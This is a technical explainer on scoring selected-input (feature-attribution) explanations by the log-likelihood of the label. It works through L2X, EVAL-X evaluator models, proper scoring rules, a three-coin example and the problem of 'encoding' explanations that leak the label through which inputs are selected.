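# Scoring explanations by how well they predict the label: the log-likelihood score and what it rewards

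## What is a selected-input explanation, and what does it mean to score one?

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a paragraph of text, and returns a prediction. People who have to act on the prediction often ask which parts of the input matter to it. One way to answer is with a selected-input explanation, which shows some of the input and hides the rest. It may show a few words, a patch of pixels or three laboratory values out of forty. Researchers call such explanations feature attributions, saliency maps or rationales, depending on the field. Some methods give each part of the input a number for its importance, then select the parts above a cut-off.

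Scoring an explanation means giving it a number so that people can compare methods. Many scores are based on prediction. If an explanation shows the inputs that matter, those inputs should carry a good deal of information about the label, the quantity to be predicted. For instance, the likelihood score is the average log-probability of the label given only the selected values.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used 1.5 million reviews from a website whose users describe beers and rate their appearance, smell, palate and taste. One reviewer gives a beer five stars for appearance and four for smell. The review also mentions style, carbonation and aroma, but the words behind the appearance rating are "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", so a good explanation of that rating highlights those words and not "caramel". Lei and colleagues' system has a generator,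 which picks words from the review, and an encoder, which predicts the rating from those words. They train the two together so that the generator picks only a few words, but enough to give nearly the same prediction as the full review. Without the limit on length, the task would be trivial because the generator could pick the whole review.

The inputs are $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and the label is $y$. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) treats an explanation method as a rule $e$ that maps $x$ to a selection $e(x)$, which is a mask of $d$ zeros and ones with a one for every input to show. For a particular mask $v$, the selected values $x_v$ are the values of the inputs that $v$ marks with a one, and the explanation is the pair $(v, x_v)$. If $x = (7, 2, 5)$ and the mask is $(0, 1, 1)$, the explanation consists of that mask and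 the values $(2, 5)$.

The pair has to include the mask because a value means little without its position. Puli and colleagues point out that a healthy person can have a heart rate above 110, while a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. In this literature, "explanation" can mean either the pair or the rule $e$ that produces it. The distinction matters because the rule has access to the whole input when it selects, while the reader gets only the pair.

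### Why explanations need a score

Different methods highlight different inputs for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 of them had often run into such disagreement. The researchers then measured disagreement among six popular methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news text, they compared the top eleven words from each method. For most pairs of methods, the share of these words that both placed at the same rank was under 0.1.

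How much explanation methods agree varies with the data. On images divided into larger regions, LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that alter the input and record how the prediction changes, gave rankings with a correlation of 0.90. At the level of single pixels, two methods based on gradients had a rank correlation of 0.001. Practitioners have no settled way to resolve such disagreements. Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either followed an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

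Part of the conflict is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that many of them compute different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that even methods in close agreement can all be wrong. Checking whether methods agree is therefore a poor substitute for directly measuring whether the selected inputs matter.

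Human judgement is an alternative that sometimes works. Lei and colleagues could check their system against about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. For appearance, 96% of the words that the system picked were in the right sentences. But this check was possible because anyone can tell which sentence of a beer review concerns its colour. Puli and colleagues observe that such checks only work where people know precisely which inputs are relevant, and people lack that knowledge for some of the most interesting predictions. For example, researchers have trained models to predict new-onset diabetes from electrocardiograms, but a reader has no established answer against which to check a highlighted stretch of the trace. Looking plausible is also weak evidence that an explanation is good. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*,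 cite earlier work in which even models with random parameters yielded explanations that seemed acceptable.

### Log-likelihood and its relatives

The selected values rarely determine the label, so a score based on prediction has to grade probabilities. The standard tools for this come from information theory, and we introduce them with a small example. Let $z$ be a fair coin and let $y$ be a noisy copy that equals $z$ with probability 0.9. We write $q$ for the true probabilities, $p$ for a forecast and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the true distribution. We use natural logarithms, so information is measured in nats.

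| Term | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | $\ln p(y)$, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome | −0.105 if that probability was 0.9; −2.303 if it was 0.1 |
| Entropy, $H(y)$ | $-\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y)]$, the average uncertainty about $y$ with nothing else known | 0.693 |
| Conditional entropy, $H(y \mid z)$ | $-\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y \mid z)]$, the average uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known | 0.325 |
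| KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$ | $\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y) - \ln p(y)]$, the average log-likelihood lost by forecasting $p$ when the truth is $q$ | 0.368 for a truth of 0.9 and a forecast of 0.5 |
| Mutual information, $I(y; z)$ | $H(y) - H(y \mid z)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $y$ from learning $z$ | 0.368 |

The last two values are equal because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the forecast made with $z$ and the one made without it. Here the best forecast without $z$ is 0.5, and a forecaster who sees $z$ can say 0.9. KL divergence depends on the order of the two forecasts, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With a truth of 0.5 and a forecast of 0.9, it is 0.511.

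Log-likelihood suits the purpose because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term: a scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest when she states the true probabilities, and lower for any other forecast. For the logarithm this follows in one line,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p(y)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p),$$

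where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the true distribution. The forecaster has no influence over the first term. The second is zero when $p = q$ and costs her something otherwise.

Suppose the true probability is 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 then scores −0.325 on average, one of 0.8 scores −0.362, and one of 0.99 scores −0.470, so underconfident and overconfident forecasts both score worse than the true probability. Some scoring rules that look reasonable lack this property. If the score were the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, a forecast of 0.9 would average 0.82 and a forecast of 1 would average 0.90.

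The result also holds when the forecaster has only partial information, as the reader of an explanation does. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) includes a theorem that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true conditional probability of the label for each observed value. For a fixed selection $v$, that probability is $q(y \mid x_v)$. In their review, scores are penalties, so lower is better. The table follows Gneiting and Raftery's sign convention, under which higher is better and a log score for a label with finitely many values never exceeds zero.

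The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, is also proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. Using the logarithm is therefore a choice, though a well-motivated one. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an article on prediction tournaments, points out that the logarithmic score gives the same total for several independent events whether one scores them separately or together. Its expected value for a correct forecast is minus the entropy, which ties the score directly to the quantities in the table. The drawback is its severity, since a forecast of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity. The article compares such a forecaster to a gambler who has staked the whole bank on the wrong outcome.

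### Explaining the data and explaining a model

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates whether applicants will repay a loan. An explanation of the data shows which facts about an applicant predict repayment, so $y$ is what applicants actually did and $q(y, x)$ is the distribution of the population. An explanation of the model shows which facts predict the model's output, which someone might want to know if the model has turned a customer down. Applicants still come from the population, but $y$ is a draw from the model's output distribution. If the model gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying, $y$ is "repays" in 80% of the draws.

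Jethani and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both treat this as a choice about where $y$ comes from. The formulas are the same either way, but the selected inputs can differ. Suppose income predicts repayment but the bank's model ignores it. An explanation of the data may well select income. There is less reason for an explanation of the model to select it, but income can still predict the model's output if it is correlated with something the model uses, and a score based on prediction will then reward selecting it.

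Puli and colleagues observe that the literature often blends the two aims. There is also some debate about which should come first. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends understanding the process that generated the data before the model, because comparing the two can reveal disparities. It does not fully endorse the stronger claim that an explanation of the data is the ground truth for an explanation of the model.

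### Three coins and four explanations

Puli and colleagues test scores on a process small enough to work through by hand. Toss three fair coins $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which comes up 0 or 1, and produce the label as follows:

$$y = \begin{cases} a \text{ with probability } 0.9, \text{ otherwise } 1 - a, & \text{if } c = 1,\\ b \text{ with probability } 0.9, \text{ otherwise } 1 - b, & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

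The 0.9 is a real-world frequency if we are explaining data, and the model's output probability if we are explaining a model.

The coin $c$ determines which of the other coins the label follows, which makes it a control-flow input. Jethani and colleagues give the medical example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, one should consult images of the heart. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

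Here are four rules for explaining the label in the coin example:

| Explanation | Shows when $c = 1$ | Shows when $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| "always c" | $c$ | $c$ |
| "always a" | $a$ | $a$ |
| "switching" | $a$ | $b$ |
| "complete" | $a$ and $c$ | $b$ and $c$ |

Puli and colleagues compare "always c" with "switching" on this same process. The other two correspond to explanations in a larger simulation they ran with five inputs. "Complete" shows two coins and the rest show one each, which matters when a user insists on short explanations.

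For the toss $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. "Always c" shows that $c$ is 1, "complete" shows that $a$ and $c$ are both 1, and "always a" and "switching" both show that $a$ is 1. If $c$ alone changes to 0, the label is 0 with probability 0.9. "Always a" still shows that $a$ is 1, while "switching" shows that $b$ is 0 and "complete" shows that $b$ and $c$ are both 0.

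On the first toss, "always a" and "switching" both show the reader only the first coin, with the value 1. "Always a" fixes the choice of coin in advance, but under "switching" the choice depends on $c$, so a reader who knows the rule can work out the value of $c$ even though the explanation never shows it.

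## How does the log-likelihood of the label score an explanation, and how is it computed?

The likelihood score grew out of L2X, a method for producing explanations introduced in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018). For each input, L2X tries to find the $k$ values that are most informative about a model's output. The user chooses $k$, and L2X searches for a selection rule that maximizes the mutual information between the selected values and the label. In that paper, the label is a draw from the model's output distribution.

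### From mutual information to log-likelihood

Take a fixed selection $v$ first. By the definitions in the table of terms above,

$$I(y; x_v) = H(y) - H(y \mid x_v) = H(y) + \mathbb{E}[\ln q(y \mid x_v)].$$

$H(y)$ does not depend on the selection, so the selection with the highest mutual information also has the highest expected log-likelihood of the label given the selected values.

The trouble is that nobody has $q(y \mid x_v)$ to hand. A model gives a probability for a complete input. To get a probability from three values out of forty, one would have to average over all the ways of filling in the other thirty-seven. Chen and colleagues put a forecast $p(y \mid x_v)$ from a neural network in its place. Because log-likelihood is a proper score, the replacement can only lose:

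$$\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y \mid x_v)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln p(y \mid x_v)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x_v) \parallel p(y \mid x_v)\big)\big] \geq 0,$$

and therefore

$$I(y; x_v) \geq H(y) + \mathbb{E}[\ln p(y \mid x_v)].$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the mutual information and equals it when the forecast probabilities are correct. Suppose the selection always shows the coin $a$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.7, as worked out below, and the mutual information is 0.082 nats. A network that forecasts 0.8 instead has an average log-likelihood of −0.639, compared with −0.611 for the true probability, so the bound is 0.054, and training the network closes the gap.

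L2X lets the selection depend on the input, and it trains the rule and the forecaster together:

$$\max_{e,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y \mid x_{e(x)})\big].$$

Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the true conditional probabilities were available, the ideal rule would pick for each input $x$ the selection $v$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(y \mid x_v) \mid x]$. In coding theory, $-\ln q$ is the length in nats of the message for an outcome, in a code built for the forecast $q$. The best explanation is therefore the one whose forecast gives the shortest expected message for the model's output.

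In principle, every subset of size $k$ needs its own forecast, and an image cut into 49 patches has 211,876 subsets of four. L2X instead uses a single network for all subsets and feeds it the whole input with the unselected values set to zero. Selection is also all-or-nothing, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L2X therefore uses a second network to give each input a weight. During training, it draws $k$ noisy vectors from these weights, each close to a vector with a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere. It then takes the largest entry at each position and multiplies the input by the result. After training, it keeps the $k$ inputs with the largest weights.

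When the two networks are trained together, "the probability of the label given the selected values" can mean the probability given those values alone, or given also that they were selected. Among all tosses with $a = 1$, the label is 1 in 70% of cases. But "switching" shows that $a = 1$ only when $c = 1$, and in those tosses the label is 1 in 90% of cases. A forecaster trained only on what "switching" shows will learn the 90%, while the selection rule in Chen and colleagues' theorem uses the 70%. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that puts many explanation methods into one framework, notes that the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the trained forecaster matches the probability given the values alone. The two can differ greatly. For example, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits until it classified 96% of them from a single selected pixel.

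### The score and its ceiling

Jethani and colleagues proposed the likelihood score, under the name EVAL-X, to remove this ambiguity. For an explanation rule $e$ it is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\big[\ln q(y \mid x_v)\big], \qquad v = e(x).$$

For each possible selection $v$, we must first compute $q(y \mid x_v)$ over the whole population, including the cases where the rule would have selected something else. We then run the rule on an input and look up the probability of the label given the selected values. When "switching" shows that $a = 1$, the score uses 0.7.

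How high can the score go? Fix an input $x$. Its label comes from $q(y \mid x)$, and the forecast is $q(y \mid x_v)$. The identity that showed log-likelihood to be a proper score applies directly, with $q(y \mid x)$ as the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y \mid x_v) \mid x\big] = -H\big(q(y \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x) \parallel q(y \mid x_v)\big).$$

Averaging over inputs gives

$$L(e) = -H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x) \parallel q(y \mid x_{e(x)})\big)\big].$$

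The first term is the ceiling, which does not depend on the explanation. It equals the negative of the uncertainty that remains about the label when every input is known. The second term is the shortfall from that ceiling, measured as the average KL divergence between the prediction from all the inputs and the prediction from the selected values. Puli and colleagues prove this result and add the condition for reaching the ceiling, which is that the two predictions agree for almost every input.

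An explanation that shows every input meets the condition trivially, and a shorter one meets it if the inputs it leaves out would not have changed the prediction. Jethani and colleagues had defined the goal of selecting inputs case by case as finding a minimal subset that meets this condition. Most explanations fall short of the goal, and the score measures by how much.

The decomposition also shows that the score can be maximised separately for each input. Because the entropy term is the same for every selection, the highest-scoring selection within a length limit is the one whose prediction is closest in KL divergence to the full prediction. This is the rule in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

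### The four coin explanations, scored

The coin example needs only three probabilities besides the 0.9 that defines it. Suppose we know only $a$. Half the time $c = 1$, and the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. The other half of the time the label follows $b$, which is independent of $a$, so the label equals $a$ with probability 0.5. The average is 0.7. By symmetry, the label also equals $b$ with probability 0.7. If we know only $c$, we know which coin the label follows but not how that coin landed, so we can only give each possible label probability 0.5.

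| Explanation | Calculation | Score (nats) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always c" | $\ln 0.5$ | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| "always a" | $0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3$ | −0.611 | 0.286 |
| "switching" | $0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3$ | −0.441 | 0.116 |
| "complete" | $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1$ | −0.325 | 0 |

In each row with two terms, the numbers in front of the logarithms are how often the label agrees or disagrees with the relevant coin, and the numbers inside are the forecast probabilities. For "always a" these match, so the forecaster is well calibrated. For "switching" they differ, because the label agrees with the shown coin 90% of the time, but the forecast based on that coin's value alone gives agreement a probability of only 0.7. "Switching" still scores higher than "always a" because the label agrees more often with the coin it shows, even though the forecast is no more confident.

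The shortfall can also be calculated directly. When "always a" explains a toss with $c = 1$, the full prediction gives 0.9 to the value of $a$ and the selected value gives 0.7, a divergence of 0.116. The divergence is the same when $c = 0$ and the two coins agree. In the remaining quarter of tosses, $c = 0$ and $b$ differs from $a$, so the full prediction gives only 0.1 to the value of $a$, and the divergence is 0.794. Three quarters of 0.116 plus one quarter of 0.794 is 0.286, as in the table, and most of this loss comes from that last quarter of tosses.

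Puli and colleagues calculate scores of −0.69 for "always c" and −0.44 for "switching". In their simulation, which adds two coins that have no effect on the label, they report about −0.6 for "always a" and −0.4 for "switching", which fits the table.

Scores in nats can be hard to picture, but $e$ raised to the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the labels that occurred. This mean is 0.50 for "always c", 0.54 for "always a", 0.64 for "switching" and 0.72 for "complete". These figures can't be interpreted on their own, because the ceiling differs between datasets. A second useful reference point is the score of an explanation that shows nothing, which is $-H(y)$, or −0.693 here, and "always c" scores no higher.

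An explanation can score worse if we reverse "switching", so that it shows $b$ when the label follows $a$ and $a$ when the label follows $b$. The shown coin now agrees with the label half the time, but the forecast still gives a probability of 0.7 that they agree, so the score is $0.5 \ln 0.7 + 0.5 \ln 0.3 = -0.780$. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a rule that regularly shows values that point to the wrong label can in principle score arbitrarily low.

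### Why explanations should be of equal size

"Complete" has the highest score in the table, but it shows two coins where the others show one. With fixed selections, showing an additional input cannot lower the score, because knowing more cannot increase the average uncertainty about the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023), a study of explanation methods that have access to the label, states that the likelihood of the true label should generally rise as important inputs are added. Comparing explanations by this score therefore requires a limit on how many inputs each one can show.

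L2X sets the limit by fixing $k$ in advance. Other methods subtract a penalty for each selected input. For digits and chest X-rays, Jethani and colleagues instead held accuracy roughly constant. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest inputs while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model trained on all inputs. Each of these approaches has to count inputs in the same unit across methods, because four sixteen-pixel patches cover more of an image than four pixels do.

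Puli and colleagues prove that no rule beats "switching" when the explanation shows one coin. When it shows two, "complete" scores −0.325 and a rule that always shows $a$ and $c$ scores −0.509.

The claim that more inputs mean a higher score holds only when the selection is fixed. A rule that always shows both $a$ and $b$ scores −0.509, since its forecast is 0.9 when the coins agree and 0.5 when they don't. It shows one more coin than "switching" does but scores lower, because "switching" uses $c$ to leave out the coin that would have made the forecast worse. So comparing the scores of explanations of different sizes can mislead in either direction.

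### What accuracy and AUROC miss

Accuracy and AUROC are more familiar measures than log-likelihood, and both can be computed from the same forecasts. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the label given the higher probability is the right one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with label 1 receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case with label 0, counting ties as half. Jethani and colleagues train their evaluator by log-likelihood but report accuracy and AUROC when they compare explanation methods.

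In the coin example, both measures give 0.5 to "always c", 0.7 to "always a", and 0.9 to both "switching" and "complete". The last two tie because forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 fall on the same side of one half and put the cases in the same order. But they differ in how much confidence the selected values justify. A reader who sees only that $a = 1$ should be 70% sure, while a reader who also sees that $c = 1$ should be 90% sure. Their log-likelihood scores differ by 0.116 nats.

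Puli and colleagues repeated their simulations with accuracy and AUROC in place of log-likelihood. Several explanations that leave out the control-flow input matched the best attainable score, which did not happen with log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is more sensitive, but it also depends on whether the forecasts are well calibrated, so an overconfident evaluator can have good accuracy and poor log-likelihoods.

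### Training the evaluator model

So far the probabilities $q(y \mid x_v)$ have come from a known process. With real data one has to estimate them, and for every selection that an explanation might make. Jethani and colleagues do it with a single network, the evaluator model:

1. Take a batch of training examples $(x, y)$.
2. For each example, toss a fair coin for every input, without looking at the example, and replace the inputs that come up tails with a mask token, a special value that no real input takes.
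3. Adjust the network to raise the average of $\ln p(y \mid \text{masked } x)$.
4. Repeat with new examples and new tosses until the network stops improving.
5. On held-out data, run the explanation rule, mask everything it does not select, give the result to the trained network, and average the log-probability of the label.

To see why this works, write $r$ for a random mask over $d$ inputs. Each of the $2^d$ masks is equally likely and none depends on the example, so the training objective is

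$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\ln p(y \mid x_r)\big] = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_r \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ln p(y \mid x_r)\big].$$

Each term of the sum is the expected log-likelihood for one fixed selection. Because the log-likelihood is a proper score, the true probability $q(y \mid x_r)$ maximises that term. A flexible enough network can maximise all the terms at once, because the mask tokens in its input identify the selection.

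The argument depends on using a mask token for hidden features and on choosing the mask independently of the example. L2X replaces hidden features with zeros instead, so in the coin example an input of $(0, 0, 1)$ could mean that all three coins are showing, only $c$ is, or $c and one other coin are. The network would have to make the same prediction in all of these cases. If the network were trained on the masks that "switching" produces, each paired with its own toss, $c$ would be 1 whenever $a$ alone was showing, and the network would learn 0.9 instead of 0.7.

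The exact probability of 0.5 matters less. Any probability strictly between zero and one gives every mask some weight and leads to the same ideal solution. With a finite network and finite data, however, the probability determines which masks the network mostly trains on. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so showing each with probability 0.5 leaves about 392 visible, give or take 14. An explanation that shows twenty pixels is unlike anything in training, and the evaluator may be wrong about it. Puli and colleagues avoid this by drawing masks from those the explanation rule actually uses and pairing them at random with training examples. For "switching", half the masks would show $a$ and half would show $b$, regardless of $c$, so the network would still learn 0.7.

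To explain a model, one can train on labels drawn at random from its output, or weight the log-probability of each class by the probability the model gives it. The weighted version is less noisy, and L2X trains with it. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022), which recasts several explanation methods as likelihood maximisation, shows that the two versions have the same expected value.

Training the evaluator takes most of the compute, but it only has to be done once for each set of labels. If the masks cover all subsets, the same evaluator can then score any number of explanation methods with one pass through the network per example. The sampling error of the average is usually small. For "switching", 1,000 held-out tosses give a standard error of 0.008 nats, while the gap between the scores of "switching" and "always a" is 0.170 nats.

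More data does not remove the evaluator's errors, which can raise or lower the score. In L2X's bound for a fixed selection, a bad forecast could only lower the result, but this is no longer guaranteed when the selection varies with the input. If the evaluator wrongly gave probability 0.9 to the value of a single coin, "switching" would score −0.325, well above its true value.

### Other ways to get the same probabilities

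Shapley values are an older way to explain predictions, crediting each input with its average contribution across many subsets. Computing them requires nearly the same quantity. One version uses the model's expected output given the values in a subset. If the label is 0 or 1 and the model outputs the probability that it is 1, that expectation is $q(y = 1 \mid x_v)$. Researchers have therefore tried many estimators. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) divides them into those that model the hidden inputs and those that estimate the prediction directly.

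The most direct option is to train a separate model on each subset. This needs no mask tokens, and the subsets don't have to share one network's capacity. The drawback is the number of models, since eleven inputs have 2,048 subsets and twenty have over a million. Only subsets that occur in the explanations need a model, which leaves two models for "switching", but a rule that adapts to every image may produce a new subset nearly every time.

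*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts this with a single surrogate regression, which is the evaluator model in another setting. The surrogate receives zeros for the hidden inputs and a list of indicators marking which inputs are hidden, so it can distinguish a hidden value from a real zero. This approach copies each training row once for every subset to be learned, instead of drawing a new mask each time. The table soon becomes too large to handle, so the paper suggests keeping only a sample of its rows. It also uses tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on a wide range of tables, as a newer way to do the regression.

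The alternative that models the hidden inputs rests on the law of total probability,

$$q(y \mid x_v) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(y \mid x) \mid x_v\big].$$

A generative model fills in the hidden inputs many times, consistently with the selected values. A predictor for complete inputs then computes the label's probability for each completion, and these probabilities are averaged. If the explanation shows that $a = 1$, then $b$ and $c$ have four equally likely completions. The label 1 has probability 0.9 for three of them and 0.1 for the fourth, where $b$ and $c$ are both 0, so the average is 0.7. Puli and colleagues estimated the scores in their simulation this way, with 500 random completions for each case.

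Their inputs were independent, so they could draw the hidden ones without considering the selected ones. Real inputs are rarely independent. If an explanation of a medical record shows that the patient is pregnant, filling in the rest carelessly might add a prostate measurement, and the predictor's response to such a record means little. The generative model has to learn how the inputs depend on one another, which for images or text is harder than predicting one label. But according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, researchers can reuse a good generative model of a popular dataset to explain any predictor on it, whereas an evaluator model has to be retrained for each predictor. The paper regards generative and surrogate models as the two most promising approaches.

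Each family includes many estimators. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tests dozens beyond those in its main comparison, from linear regression with interactions to nearest neighbours and boosting. For the likelihood score, Puli and colleagues suggest choosing the estimator, its settings, or a mixture of estimators by average log-likelihood on held-out data with random subsets of inputs. This comparison is fair as long as the subsets are chosen independently of the examples, because a better forecast has a higher expected log-likelihood for any fixed subset.

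A method that needs less computation skips estimation and gives the masked input straight to the original model. Chen and colleagues used this to test L2X on a classifier of film reviews. They kept the ten selected words and blanked out the rest. The classifier's prediction matched its prediction on the full review over 90% of the time, a measure they call post-hoc accuracy. Jethani and colleagues object that the original model was not trained on inputs with most of their values missing, so its output on them need not be close to $q(y \mid x_v)$. In the coin example, the two can be far apart. With $a = 1$ selected and zeros in the other two places, a perfect model of the full process treats $b$ and $c$ as 0 and predicts that the label follows $b$. It therefore gives the label 1 a probability of 0.1, when the correct probability is 0.7.

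### A check against 2,048 models

How close does one randomly masked network come to a separate model for every subset? Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with eleven inputs each. One of the eleven is a control-flow input. For each dataset they trained all 2,048 models, treated those as the ground truth, and scored the selections of four explanation methods both ways. Besides L2X, the methods were INVASE, which also trains its rule and forecaster together, the researchers' own REAL-X, which trains the forecaster on random masks, and BASE-X, a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the two together. The gaps were largest on the first dataset:

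| Method | AUROC from the evaluator model | AUROC from the per-subset models |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 |

The evaluator model gave the lower figure in all twelve comparisons. On the other two datasets the gap was never more than 0.005. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the differences are small and that the trend among the methods is the same. This is nearly right, since REAL-X comes first in every column, but L2X and INVASE swap ranks on the first dataset. A difference of about 0.01 between two methods is therefore too small to rely on.

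The test is also a weaker check on the likelihood score than it appears, because it uses AUROC, which depends only on how the evaluator orders cases. An evaluator that output 0.9 instead of 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.3 would have the same AUROC, but the log-likelihood of "switching" would rise by 0.116 nats. Agreement on AUROC is good evidence that the evaluator orders cases correctly on eleven inputs with 10,000 training examples. It is weaker evidence about the probabilities, or about an image with hundreds of pixels, where nobody can train the models to check against.

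## How can an explanation predict the label when the values it shows do not?

In the digit experiment mentioned earlier, Jethani and colleagues set L2X to show one of the 784 pixels in each image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network that L2X trains to predict the digit from its explanations was right for 96.0% of the test images, close to the 97.8% for a model given every pixel. The evaluator model, given the same single pixels, was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits.

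Both figures come from the same explanations, so the extra accuracy must come from the pixel's position, not its brightness. L2X trains two networks together. The selector sees the whole image and chooses the pixel, and the predictor sees only the result and predicts the digit. If the selector recognises the digit and always picks one pixel for 3s and another for 8s, the predictor can learn which pixel goes with which digit. This code emerges without anyone designing it because training rewards the two networks for correct predictions. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry up to 6.66 nats, which is enough because identifying one of ten digits takes at most 2.30.

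The evaluator model never learns the code, because it was trained on random masks. A new model trained on L2X's explanations could learn it, and *Don't be fooled* warns of this problem with scores that rely on retraining.

### Why joint training favours a code

INVASE, which also trains its two networks jointly, charges a penalty for every input shown instead of fixing the number in advance. Its objective amounts to

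$$\max_{e,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y \mid e(x), x_{e(x)}) - \lambda\,|e(x)|\big],$$

where $|e(x)|$ is the number of inputs shown and $\lambda$ is the price of each. The forecast depends on both the mask and the selected values, and the objective gives the same credit for information from either.

Jethani and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that when the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than inputs, the best solution never shows more than one input. This is because $d$ inputs give $d + 1$ masks that show at most one of them, which is enough to assign a separate mask to every class. The selector classifies the input and picks the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the mask. Prediction is then perfect, so showing more inputs would increase the penalty without improving prediction.

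A companion result covers noisy labels, where the masks have to stand for different probability forecasts instead of different classes. The number of inputs needed grows slowly with the number of distinct forecasts. With 784 pixels, there are 307,721 masks of at most two pixels, and each can stand for a different forecast.

Suppose that the label comes from a decision tree in which some inputs, called control-flow inputs, only decide which branch to take, and each branch ends in its own set of inputs that determine the label's probabilities. By Lemma 2, joint training favors leaving out the control-flow inputs. The proof compares a selector that shows every input along the path with one that shows only those at the end. Because each branch ends in a different set of inputs, the predictor can identify the branch from the mask. Both selectors therefore allow equally good predictions, but the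 second has a smaller penalty because it shows fewer inputs.

In the coin example, "switching" is the second kind of selector. A jointly trained predictor learns to give probability 0.9 to the value shown, so the objective is $-0.325 - \lambda$. "Complete" allows the same forecasts but shows two coins, so its objective is $-0.325 - 2\lambda$.

The proof of Lemma 2 doesn't cover every selector, and some others show fewer values on average. One such selector shows $c$ when the three coins favour the label 1, and nothing otherwise. The predictor again forecasts 0.9 for the favoured label, but the rule shows only half a coin on average, so the objective rises to $-0.325 - \lambda/2$. The likelihood score of this rule is −0.693, the same as for an explanation that shows nothing. With the digits, too, the jointly trained predictor does better than the selected values justify.

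Codes can also arise from the way a method fills in hidden inputs. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. If the method replaces hidden values with zero, it can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a zero there means warm weather. The explanations then make temperature look irrelevant on all warm days, with no loss of accuracy. The paper shows that a system can hide a deciding input this way at least as often as its most common condition occurs, which is half the time if warm and cold days are equally likely.

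### A definition of encoding

These examples share a feature that Puli and colleagues turned into a definition. Someone who receives an explanation learns two things: the selected values, and the fact that the rule selected those inputs. Let $E_v$ equal 1 if the rule selects $v$ and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if the label still depends on $E_v$ once the selected values are known. In symbols, there must be explanations $(v, w)$, with positive total probability, for which

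$$q(y \mid x_v = w,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = w).$$

"Switching" meets the definition because the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7 given only $a = 1$, and rises to 0.9 when we also know that the rule selected $a$.

Puli and colleagues show that the definition is equivalent to two conditions that must hold together for some selection that the rule makes:

1. The selected values do not settle whether the rule would select those inputs: $q(E_v = 1 \mid x_v) \neq 1$.
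2. Given the selected values, the label's probability differs between cases where the rule selects those inputs and cases where it doesn't: $q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v, E_v = 0)$.

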